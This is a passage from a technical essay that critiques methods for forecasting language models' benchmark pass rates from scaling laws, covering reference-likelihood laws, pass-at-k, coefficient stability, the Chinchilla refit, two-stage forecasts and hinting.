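In the GSM8K backtests, the first version's coefficients put the target's pass-at-10,000 at about 96 percent, so the higher relative errors at large k come from a score near its ceiling. Reference likelihood's slight disadvantage there could amount to one or two percentage points of pass rate. Relative error is also sensitive to chance at such scores. When the true pass rate is 95 percent, a single success in 32,768 attempts at a previously unsolved problem changes −log(pass-at-10,000) by about 5 percent.

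Near a pass rate of 100 percent, predictions that look similar can imply very different failure rates. A prediction of 90 percent implies ten times as many unsolved problems as one of 99 percent. The logarithmic error captures that difference, so neither measure is right for every purpose.

The backtest also measures only the size of the error, not its direction. An average miss of 10 percent could mean that the forecasts were all too high, all too low or a mix of both. The direction matters when a forecast is used to warn of a dangerous capability, because an underestimate could mean no warning.

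### Different results on MATH

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the procedure on MATH, and the laws ranked differently by how stable their coefficients were. The table again compares the exponents by how many orders of magnitude below the target the fit could stop before they began to change.

| Exponent | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (α) | 1.5–2.5 | 3 |
| Parameters (β) | 1.5–2.5 | 3 |
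| Tokens (γ) | 1.5–2.5 | 1 |
| Reference likelihood (κ) | About 5 | 2 |

The exponent on reference likelihood fell from most stable of the four to third. The exponent on tokens was the least stable, settling only when the fit included checkpoints with a tenth of the target's compute. For a new model, trusting this coefficient would first require a training run with a tenth of the planned compute.

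In their ICLR abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues nonetheless call the reference-likelihood law "uniquely stable" and cite the five orders of magnitude without naming a benchmark. They make the same claim in their online summary after listing both GSM8K and MATH as benchmarks, but the description is accurate only for GSM8K.

They do not know why the results differ. The models are not an obvious cause, because the same family was tested on both benchmarks. If reference likelihood gave steady coefficients only because it captures differences in size and training length, it should have done so on MATH too. The cause is more likely to be the problems, their reference solutions or the criteria for a correct answer.

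One possible cause is the average used for the likelihood, which depends mostly on the few most likely reference solutions. The problems these solutions belong to may be less representative of the rest on MATH than on GSM8K. Refitting the law with an average of log-likelihoods would test this without new training or sampling.

Guessing may also contribute to the change in stability. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, many of them small, so a tiny model can occasionally produce the right one without solving the problem. MATH answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, which are harder to guess. If the low end of the GSM8K curve partly measures how well a model guesses plausible numbers, its smoothness may not carry over to benchmarks where guessing is harder. Nobody has tested this explanation.

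### Why the number of attempts changes the law

The fitted coefficients depend on k, the number of attempts. On GSM8K, the compute exponent rose from 0.121 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the part of −log(pass-at-k) above the irreducible error by 24 percent at k = 1 and by 58 percent at k = 10,000. The irreducible error fell to zero by about k = 100, leaving a pure power law.

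The change follows from how repeated attempts combine. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For any one problem, this probability falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.05, it is about 60 percent after ten attempts and 0.6 percent after a hundred.

The average over a benchmark falls more slowly because it includes problems of very different difficulty. As k grows, the easy problems drop out and the remaining failures come from problems with ever smaller p. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

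∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is close to a power law. Other distributions give other exponents, depending on how many problems have success rates near zero. This is how exponential improvement on every single problem can produce the power law in k that Krajewski and colleagues observed on HumanEval.

The same reasoning explains why compute can matter more when k is large. On an invented benchmark, a weaker model's success rates might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, and a stronger model's between 0 and 10 percent.

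| Attempts (k) | Weaker model's pass-at-k | Stronger model's pass-at-k | Fall in −log(pass-at-k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 43% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 90% |

If every success rate rises tenfold, −log(pass-at-k) falls from 5.3 to 3.0 with one attempt. With many attempts, −log(pass-at-k) is approximately the share of problems left unsolved, and the tenfold rise cuts it by a factor of ten. The same improvement in the model therefore produces a steeper curve at large k. The real exponents rose gradually with k because real benchmarks have a less regular mix of problems.

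Repeated attempts also remove the irreducible error if the limiting model has some chance of solving every problem. With one attempt, the first version's compute law had an irreducible error of about 2, which implies that a Pythia model with unlimited compute would solve only 13.5 percent of problems. If its success rate were 13.5 percent on every problem, it would almost never fail 100 times in a row. The law in N and D had an irreducible error of 3.87, which implies a limit of 2.1 percent. At that rate, the chance that every attempt fails is about 12 percent for 100 attempts and 0.2 percent for 300. This matches the reported results, where the irreducible error reached zero near k = 100 for the compute law and near k = 300 for the law in N and D.

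The irreducible error means little at k = 1. The two limits estimate how well an unlimited model would do, and they differ by a factor of six even though they come from fits to the same pass rates. Those fits forecast the 12-billion-parameter model almost equally well. Models outside the Pythia family now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so neither limit applies to language models in general.

On MATH, the fitted irreducible error was still 0.45 at k = 10,000, which implies a maximum pass rate of 64 percent. If the fit holds, a Pythia-style model with unlimited compute would still fail more than a third of the problems after 10,000 attempts at each. That would happen if many problems had success rates far below one in 10,000. But no model in the data is near that limit, and the fitted value could equally be an artifact of extrapolation.

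The compute exponent was 0.58 on MATH and 0.375 on GSM8K. This difference does not show that compute helps more with competition problems, because the two benchmarks have different irreducible errors at this k and their exponents are not directly comparable. A law with a positive irreducible error must have a steeper exponent to pass through the same points, since only part of the error can shrink.

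Sampling and fitting choices can also change an exponent. The first version of the paper used a different rule for how many attempts to draw, and reported a GSM8K exponent of 0.325 for k = 10,000 instead of 0.375. With a 100-fold increase in compute, the lower exponent reduces −log(pass-at-k) to 22 percent of its starting value and the higher one reduces it to 18 percent. This difference barely affects the predicted pass rate when the score is already near 100 percent, but it suggests that the second decimal place of an exponent is not very reliable.

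Schaeffer and colleagues describe k as a "control lever" that changes both the coefficients and how predictable performance is. Raising k can help because a model that almost never succeeds on one attempt may have a measurable chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand. But it does not always improve the forecast. On GSM8K, forecasting at k = 10,000 required fitted models closer to the target than forecasting at k = 1 did. Changing k also changes what is being forecast, so a company whose product makes one attempt needs to forecast pass-at-1, even if pass-at-10,000 follows a cleaner curve.

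### One family and one target

The ranking by forecast error is weak evidence because it rests on a single target model. Each law predicted that model's score at each k, and those scores all came from the same pool of attempts. Small differences between the laws could easily reverse with another target, especially one with a different ratio of tokens to parameters. Repeating the fits under different compute caps does not solve this, because it changes the data used in the fit but not the target.

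The checkpoints are not independent, because the fit uses at most 72 data points from nine training runs, and an unusual run affects up to eight of them. Under high caps, the fit also includes earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model whose final score is the target. Forecasting the end of a run from its first 30 billion tokens is easier than forecasting a model whose training has not started, although both count as extrapolating over one order of magnitude.

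Using checkpoints from partway through training introduces the learning-rate problem described earlier, because the target model completed its schedule but most of the checkpoints used to predict it did not. Schaeffer and colleagues expect a more controlled set of models to improve the results. Their design would be much stronger with separate, completed runs at several ratios of tokens to parameters and more than one large model held out as a target.

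## Whether stable coefficients mean accurate forecasts

On GSM8K, the reference-likelihood law had much the steadiest coefficients, yet it forecast the largest Pythia model no better than the other two laws did. The two results are compatible, because a forecast error has two parts and stability affects only one of them. Suppose an analyst fits a law once to the cheaper models and once to every model, including the target. Then

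actual value − forecast = (actual value − full fit) + (full fit − forecast)

The forecast comes from the cheaper models, and the full fit is the target's value on the curve fitted to all of them. The first bracket is the misfit, the target's distance from the curve even when the target is in the fit. The second is the drift, which appears because the coefficients change as costlier models are added. An invented example shows how a steady law and an unsteady one can make the same error:

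| | Steady law | Unsteady law |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Full fit | 3.30 | 3.05 |
| Forecast from cheaper models | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Misfit | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Drift | −0.03 | −0.28 |

Both forecasts are 11 percent too high. If the misfit and the drift have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a law with unstable coefficients can, by luck, forecast more accurately than one with stable coefficients.

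The GSM8K results fit this account. For both 1 and 100 attempts, the compute law's error leveled off at about 10 percent, at roughly the distance where its coefficients settled. Little drift remained by then, so most of that error must be misfit, which steadier coefficients would not have removed. Even in the full fit, the law in N and D had a comparatively large error on the largest checkpoint, and all of that error is misfit.

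The reference-likelihood law's stable coefficients should improve its forecasts at long distances, where the other laws drift, but the summary by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't establish whether they do. It describes the law's error only as comparable overall and gives no distance at which its forecasts become reliable.

### Coefficients that compensate for each other

Drifting coefficients don't always mean a drifting forecast, because several coefficients can change together and leave the curve almost where it was. Take the laws y = 5·x^(−0.2) and y = 0.5 + 4.5·x^(−0.24):

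| x | No irreducible error | Irreducible error of 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.15 | 3.09 | −2% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 57% |

From x = 1 to 100, the curves differ by at most about 2 percent, which ordinary measurement noise could hide. If y is −log(pass rate), they predict pass rates of 61 and 46 percent at x = 100,000. A close fit within the observed range is therefore weak evidence that a curve will forecast accurately. For example, the broken power law fitted Krajewski and colleagues' runs best but forecast worse than the simple power law.

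The irreducible error E is the hardest coefficient to estimate from small models because it makes up a small share of their total. In the second law, that share is a tenth at x = 1, a quarter at x = 100 and nearly two thirds at x = 100,000, so E is the most important coefficient for large models.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about E is tied to uncertainty about the prefactor and the exponent, and that the effect of an uncertain exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. If the curve is correct at the edge of the data but its exponent is wrong by 0.02, the predicted error above E is off by about 5 percent one order of magnitude beyond the data and by about 15 percent three orders of magnitude beyond it.

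Fitted prefactors depend on fitted exponents because prefactors are extrapolated far outside the data. In the Hoffmann law, A is the value of the size term for a model with one parameter, far smaller than any model in the data. If the data fix the size term's value at a billion parameters, raising its exponent by 0.01 requires multiplying A by 10^0.09, or about 1.23, to keep that value the same.

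Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found this pattern across many model families. They collected results for 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws for loss. Three combinations of the five coefficients accounted for 99.49 percent of the variation in the coefficients. The logarithm of A rose almost linearly with the exponent on N, and the logarithm of B did the same with the exponent on D, though families trained on repeated passes over the same data followed a different line for D. They suggest that the law may need fewer free coefficients. The arithmetic above would produce some of this pattern anyway.

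Comparing the steadiness of exponents between laws is also misleading when their covariates have different ranges. Compute varies by five orders of magnitude in the Pythia fits, so a change of 0.1 in its exponent alters the predicted ratio between the two ends of the range by a factor of 3.2. If −log(GoldProb) varies only threefold, as in the earlier illustration from 60 nats to 20, the same change in its exponent alters that ratio by 12 percent. The forecast for the target would be better to track than the coefficients, because it is in the same units for every law.

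### Hoffmann's very steady coefficients

Coefficients can also look steady because the fitting software failed. Hoffmann and colleagues used their law in N and D to estimate that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) doubted that about 400 training runs could determine the exponent so precisely. They recovered 245 of the runs from a published plot, where the color of each point showed the model's loss, and refitted the law without five outliers.

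To estimate the uncertainty they used bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the law, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors:

| Coefficient | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Size prefactor (A) | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Size exponent (β) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
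| Token prefactor (B) | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Token exponent (γ) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refit puts the exponent for optimal model size at 0.513, with an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide. Hoffmann's interval was about one fiftieth of that width. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval that narrow would take at least half a million runs. (Besiroglu and colleagues say 600,000, because they round the ratio of the widths up from 46 to 50.)

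One of Hoffmann's coauthors confirmed that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit because the software averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them. It also stopped early on every bootstrap sample, so the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values and the confidence intervals were very narrow.

The two sets of coefficients predict similar losses but imply very different ratios of tokens to parameters. For Chinchilla itself, Hoffmann's coefficients predict a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97, a difference of less than 3 percent, because Hoffmann's higher token term largely offsets its lower irreducible error. But at that scale Hoffmann's coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla was trained at and the one Hoffmann's other two methods supported. Even the refit gives a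 wide range for larger runs, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP.

Conversely, a conclusion can hold even when the coefficients are unstable. Putting the five outliers back raises B sixfold, to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but moves the exponent for optimal model size only from 0.513 to 0.512.

### How much the fitting procedure matters

A forecaster makes many small choices when fitting a law, and most papers say little about them. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied analysis code. Most papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50. A majority of the surveyed papers did not validate their laws in any way that Li and colleagues considered meaningful, and researchers had not agreed on how far a law can be extrapolated.

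Li and colleagues then refitted the Hoffmann law to three collections of models, changing one choice at a time. Some of the results show that the estimated optimum can depend on which runs are included, which should worry anyone who relies on a single fit. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Neither subset included the usual ratio of 20.

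The fitted coefficients also depended on where the search started. On the recovered Chinchilla data, an optimizer that started at Hoffmann's published coefficients returned almost the same ones, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit. An analyst who starts from published coefficients may therefore appear to confirm them.

Better optimization does not remove the problem, because several different curves may fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated ten artificial data points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2 percent noise, and fitted the three-coefficient compute law. Two of the fits differed by less than 0.12 percent in objective value. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

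Mlodozeniec and Frei also developed a program that finds the full range of predictions from near-best fits. It divides the possible coefficients into boxes and calculates the best fit possible in each box. It discards boxes that can't come close to the best fit found so far and splits the others into smaller ones. In the artificial example, every curve within 1 percent of the best fit predicts a value between 0.12 and 0.24 at the distant target.

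The formula that generated the data gives about 0.045 there, which is outside the range. The true curve becomes less steep at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and then keeps falling. A single power law can fit that bend only by adding an irreducible error, which makes its forecast level off too soon. An uncertainty range built from one form of law accounts only for uncertainty in that law's coefficients, so it omits the error from choosing the wrong form.

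When the five-coefficient Hoffmann law was fitted to four real sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. Part of this disagreement came from poor optimization, since the standard fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit. The corresponding differences in loss are also smaller than these factors suggest. With the compute exponent of 0.154 derived earlier, 14 times the compute lowers the error above E by only a third.

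One of the four sets was the Delphi ladder, whose developers forecast their largest run's loss to within 0.2 percent. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when other curves would have fitted the small runs about as well.

### How accurate forecasts are in practice

Even with a good scaling law, Choshen and colleagues typically got an error of about 4 percent at best when predicting loss. Repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the result by up to 3.5 percent, and no covariate known before training can predict that variation. A law with 4 percent error is still useful, because assuming that the target model would do no better than the best model trained with less compute gave an average error of 18 percent.

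They also kept A and the exponent on N from drifting by fixing them at values from an earlier study of other models, and estimated only the remaining coefficients for each new family. For the open model OLMo, the forecast from checkpoints with 1 billion parameters was within 1 percent of the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model. For Meta's OPT family, the forecast for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 25 percent when it started from 13 billion parameters and by 15 percent when it started from 30 billion. A and the exponent on N were equally stable in both families, so their stability did not indicate which forecast would be accurate.

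### What stability is good for

Checking stability is useful because a forecaster can do it before training the target model, whereas the forecast error is unknown until afterward. Drifting coefficients can reveal that a law has the wrong form. Suppose the true curve is 0.5 + 4.5·x^(−0.24) and an analyst fits a pure power law to each tenfold step in turn. The exponents are 0.21, 0.19, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.10. The analyst could tell from this decline that the curve was flattening and would stop extrapolating the early slope.

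*Foundations of the Scaling Law* similarly recommends checking for trends in the gaps between the fitted curve and the small runs before committing a larger budget. But this check may reveal a problem late. With 2 percent noise in each measurement, the fall from 0.21 to 0.19 could easily be chance, and clear evidence appears only after x = 100. On MATH, the token exponent settled so late that long forecasts from the law in N and D are hard to trust.

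Stability can also save money, because once the coefficients and the forecast have settled, training another expensive model for the fit will probably not change the forecast. Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe minimum and say they can be small. They often found it better to train several small models than one large one, because a single odd run can spoil a fit. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was one such run.

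They also got better forecasts by including checkpoints from partway through training, if they dropped the earliest ones. Leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut errors for OPT and Pythia from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Li and colleagues found that such checkpoints did not reliably help in their own refits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the training settings rigorously, though it too advises care in extrapolating them.

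Early stability on GSM8K is an advantage of the reference-likelihood law. It suggests that a developer could learn the relation between likelihood and pass rate from models that take very little compute to train, but it doesn't show that the relation will be accurate for the target.

### A fairer comparison of the three laws

A better test would compare the laws' forecasts at the same distances and on several targets. Schaeffer and colleagues could do some of this with the attempts they have already sampled. Besides the 12-billion-parameter model, they could use the finished 6.9- and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models as targets, and forecast each from other models' checkpoints one, two and three orders of magnitude below it. Reporting the misfit and the drift separately would show whether the likelihood law's stability helps at the longer distances.

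*Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a law in N and D to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then predicted the losses of five models trained afterward with up to 113 times as much compute. All five predictions were within 1 percent, which is far more convincing than one accurate prediction would be. However, the models are not language models and the law predicts loss, so the result provides little evidence about pass rates.

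Each forecast should also come with an interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that bootstrapping alone makes the interval too narrow, because it measures how much the fitted curve varies but not how far a new model may lie from it. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past forecasting errors. The analyst fits the law to the smaller runs, predicts the larger ones, and records the logarithm of the ratio of each predicted value to the actual one. If the middle 80 percent of these errors run from −0.08 to 0.05, a forecast of 3.0 gets an interval from 3.0·e^(−0.05) to 3.0·e^(0.08), or 2.85 to 3.25.

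An interval built from backtest errors includes both misfit and drift, but only at the distances that the backtests covered. Errors from forecasts over one order of magnitude are weak evidence of how large the error will be over three. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict a range of possible accuracies at a given amount of compute, with the median as its main forecast. A comparison of methods should report both how wide the intervals are and how often they contain the true result, since a very wide interval will almost always contain it.

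For the reference-likelihood law, the interval would also have to allow for uncertainty in the target's likelihood, which the GSM8K backtests took as known.

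## Whether the covariate can be known before training

A developer chooses the compute budget, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens before training starts, so it can use any of them in a scaling law for a planned model. It can also compare plans, for example by predicting the effect of ten times the compute budget. The developer can measure reference likelihood only on a trained model, and the reference-likelihood law does not take a compute budget as an input.

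Schaeffer and colleagues take the early stability of the law's coefficients on GSM8K as a sign of "a robust signal for long-range forecasting". But their paper gives no curve for predicting likelihood from compute, parameters or tokens, so the backtest almost certainly used the likelihood measured on the finished target model. If so, the backtest's five orders of magnitude don't show how far ahead anyone can predict a pass rate from scale.

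The near-tie between the three laws is also weaker evidence for likelihood because the likelihood law had access to that measurement, while the other two used only numbers that the developer knew before training.

### From scale to likelihood to score

To use reference likelihood in a real forecast, a developer must predict the likelihood from scale and then the pass rate from the likelihood. Write ℓ for −log(GoldProb), and suppose that both stages follow laws of the usual form:

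ℓ = ℓ∞ + S·C^(−s)

−log(pass-at-k) = ξ₀ + K₀·ℓ^κ

Here ℓ∞ is the part of ℓ that no amount of compute removes, and S and s are the prefactor and exponent of the first stage. If ℓ∞ and ξ₀ are both zero, putting the first law into the second gives

−log(pass-at-k) = K₀·S^κ·C^(−sκ)

This is the compute law again, with exponent α = sκ. A positive ξ₀ just becomes the compute law's irreducible error. With K₀ = 0.01 and κ = 1.5, as in the earlier illustration, and ℓ = 60·C^(−0.1), the two stages together give 4.65·C^(−0.15). A developer could have fitted that curve directly to the pass rates.

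Even a very stable second stage can't make the first accurate over a longer range. If the developer knows K₀ and κ exactly and ξ₀ is zero, any error in the forecast comes from ℓ, which the second stage raises to the power κ. If the predicted ℓ is 10 percent too high and κ is 1.5, the predicted −log(pass-at-k) is 15 percent too high. A small relative error is multiplied by about κ. (If ξ₀ is positive, this applies only to the part of −log(pass-at-k) above ξ₀.) The exponent κ rises with the number of attempts, so forecasts of pass-at-10,000 are more sensitive to errors in ℓ than forecasts of pass-at-1.

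Even a small error in the first stage matters over a long extrapolation. If the developer's estimate of s is off by 0.01, then after five orders of magnitude the predicted ℓ is off by 12 percent and the predicted −log(pass-at-k) by 19 percent.

The assumption that ℓ∞ is zero is also doubtful. Even a model with unlimited compute could not predict with certainty which of many correct solutions the benchmark's creators wrote down, so some of ℓ should remain. Two possible first stages, ℓ = 60·C^(−0.12) and ℓ = 10 + 50·C^(−0.155), with C measured relative to the smallest model, differ by about 1 percent or less from C = 1 to C = 100. At C = 100,000, they give 15.1 and 18.4, which the same second stage turns into pass rates of 56 and 45 percent. When ℓ is close to ℓ∞, the part of −log(pass-at-k) above its limit falls with exponent s instead of sκ, so a single power law fitted to small models would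 overestimate the pass rates of larger ones.

Two-stage forecasts can still be useful, because the first stage can use small models whose scores are near zero. The gain depends on how well scale predicts likelihood, which the Pythia study doesn't report. Schaeffer and colleagues could test this without new sampling. For each compute cap, they would fit ℓ as a function of parameters and tokens on the checkpoints under the cap, predict ℓ for the target, and use that prediction in the second stage instead of the measured value.

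### Llama 3

Other groups have made complete two-stage forecasts, including Bhagia and colleagues, who used a ladder of small models to make one for OLMo 2. Meta made one for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP to predict the likelihood of the correct answer on ARC-Challenge from training compute. Meta then converted the likelihood into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than any of the small ones. The forecast extrapolated over between three and four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

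This is an impressive extrapolation, but ARC-Challenge accuracy was easy to forecast for so large a model. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, accuracy hardly changes with likelihood, so even a fairly poor first-stage estimate of likelihood would have given a good forecast. The test was also multiple-choice, so one successful forecast is little evidence that the method would work for generated solutions.

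### The Delphi ladder

The accuracy of the largest Delphi model on GSM8K is a harder case. That model used 10^23 FLOP and solved 25.9 percent of the problems, while every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solved 2 percent or less. Will Held forecast the accuracy in two stages in a 2026 post about the ladder on Open Athena's blog. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, he first predicted the bits per byte of the worked solutions from compute, then accuracy from bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the length of the text in bytes. He fitted the second stage on eleven stronger models from outside the ladder because the small Delphi models' scores were all near zero.

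The appendix to *Hinted Scaling Laws* repeats this procedure and varies how many of the Delphi models go into the fit. It uses the ladder's original ten models, and its measurements of bits per byte differ from Held's by 0.84 percent on average and 2.09 percent at most.

They first fitted both stages to the smaller Delphi models alone. The second stage was therefore fitted only to scores near zero, so it predicted almost zero for the largest model too, and the forecasts missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. The small models' likelihoods were informative, but the data didn't show how to convert them into accuracy.

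Adding the eleven outside models fixed the second stage, but the first stage's predictions of bits per byte drifted away from the true value as the fit relied on smaller models. The largest Delphi model lies close to the steepest part of the S-curve, where small errors in bits per byte produce large errors in accuracy, so the accuracy forecasts were poor.

To see how sensitive that position is, suppose accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent as bits per byte fall by 0.2, and the target has 0.5 bits per byte and 25.9 percent accuracy.

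| Error in predicted bits per byte | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4% too high | 18% |
| 2% too high | 22% |
| None | 26% |
| 2% too low | 30% |
| 4% too low | 35% |

On such a curve, an error as large as the biggest gap between the two teams' measurements of the same model would move the forecast by about 4 points. The Delphi team forecast overall loss very accurately, but that doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on a few hundred math solutions.

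Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that borrowing outside models also requires public models that already score higher than the planned one. A company training the most capable model in the world has no such models to borrow, though a forecast of dangerous capabilities would be most useful in that case.

### Hinting

In their main proposal, van Adrichem and colleagues keep compute as the covariate and use the reference solution to make the benchmark easier. They give a small model part of the solution and measure how often it then gets the right answer. The hint level, H, is how much of the solution the model is given, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

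The experiments used three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of the solution, and masking shows all of it with a random share of the words hidden. Logit mixing takes a stronger model's raw score for each possible next token, multiplies it by H, adds it to the small model's score and samples each token from the result. On Delphi, the stronger model (the teacher) was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt.

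The hints bring small models off the floor. With half the words masked, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward solves more than 7 percent of the GSM8K problems. More help acts much like more compute, so one law can describe both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

Here σ is the standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is a floor on accuracy, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The analyst fits the law's six coefficients to the small models at every hint level, then sets H to 0 and C to the target's compute.

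Hinting avoids the problem with reference likelihood because both inputs are known before training. The forecaster chooses the hint level, which is zero for the target by definition.

With logit mixing, a fit to Delphi models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the accuracy of the largest model, which used three orders of magnitude more compute, to within 3 percentage points. An S-curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP. Across nine sets of fitted models, forecasts with hints were off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

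Part of the improvement on Delphi came from better data, because the researchers trained extra copies of the smaller models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. With only one seed per budget, the average error of logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The plain S-curve was also a weak baseline when the fitted models scored near zero. For extrapolations beyond ten times the compute on Delphi, the two simpler hints erred in opposite directions, with masking alone forecasting much too low and truncation much too high. Their average did well because these errors canceled, but they may not cancel on another benchmark.

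A hint also has to distinguish between weak models. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that gives the right answer with probability H. A model that solves a share p of the problems unaided then scores H + (1 − H)·p. Two models that never succeed unaided both score H, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. The researchers prove that hinted scores can't improve any forecast when they are a fixed function of the unhinted scores, as they are here. A partial solution is more useful because a better model can finish more of it.

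Hinting needs correct worked solutions, as reference likelihood does. Logit mixing also needs a good teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. When the teacher came from the same family as the models under test, it sometimes mentioned the "hint" in its answers, and the forecasts were poor. The 3-point error is encouraging but not yet a reliable guide to how hinting will do elsewhere, because it is for one model, the largest in the Delphi family, and Delphi is the only family in the study built as a scaling ladder on one data recipe.

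### Token-level measures of a reference solution

A reference solution can give more information than its total likelihood. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) runs a model over a solution written by an expert (in practice, a stronger language model) and records several quantities at each token, including the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token is among the model's top one, two, three or five choices. It combines ten such quantities with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics from a single pass over the text.

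To test forecasting, they used checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted accuracy as a function of a proxy metric on checkpoints up to step 80,000, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They repeated this with the proxy replaced by loss on ordinary web text, and then by the number of steps, which stands in for compute because the model's size is fixed. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

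| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

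On average, the proxy metrics had less than half the error of the other two predictors, and they were the best choice on five benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call the proxy forecast "comparable" on the rest, which is fair for BoolQ, Social IQa and PIQA but not for ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA.

The larger problem is that the proxy's value at step 1.4 million was apparently measured, not predicted. The paper doesn't state this, but its plots for WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge show the final checkpoint at a definite proxy value, and the text describes no step for predicting it. Loss is plotted the same way. Comparing the proxy with loss is therefore fair, since both are measured on the finished model, but comparing it with compute is unfair because the number of steps was known before training.

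In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics themselves. They fitted a power law to the checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicted the values at step 1.3 million, nearly four times as far. The average error was 3 percent of the range that the proxy covered during training. If accuracy rose linearly by 40 points over that range, this would add only about 1.2 points of error to the predicted accuracy. The added error would be larger where accuracy changes more steeply with the proxy.

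Each stage looks promising, but nobody has combined them. The 4-fold test used six hard reasoning benchmarks and the 18-fold test used ten easier multiple-choice ones. Both follow a single model through training, so neither shows whether a proxy's value on small models predicts its value on a larger one. The selection procedure picked metrics other than likelihood, and for nine of the ten benchmarks the metric was how often the expert's token was among the model's top choices. This supports using reference solutions more than it supports the covariate that Schaeffer and colleagues chose.

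Before any large model exists, a developer can also guide a decision by measuring the likelihood of reference solutions under small models. Koh and colleagues did this with rBridge to choose training data. In the same DataDecide collection of 25 datasets, Patel and colleagues used a proxy metric based on the five likeliest tokens. With this metric, small models that took about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute ranked more than 85 percent of dataset pairs correctly. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. This only ranks the datasets, so a developer who needs to know the large model's score still has to extrapolate.

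### When the model already exists

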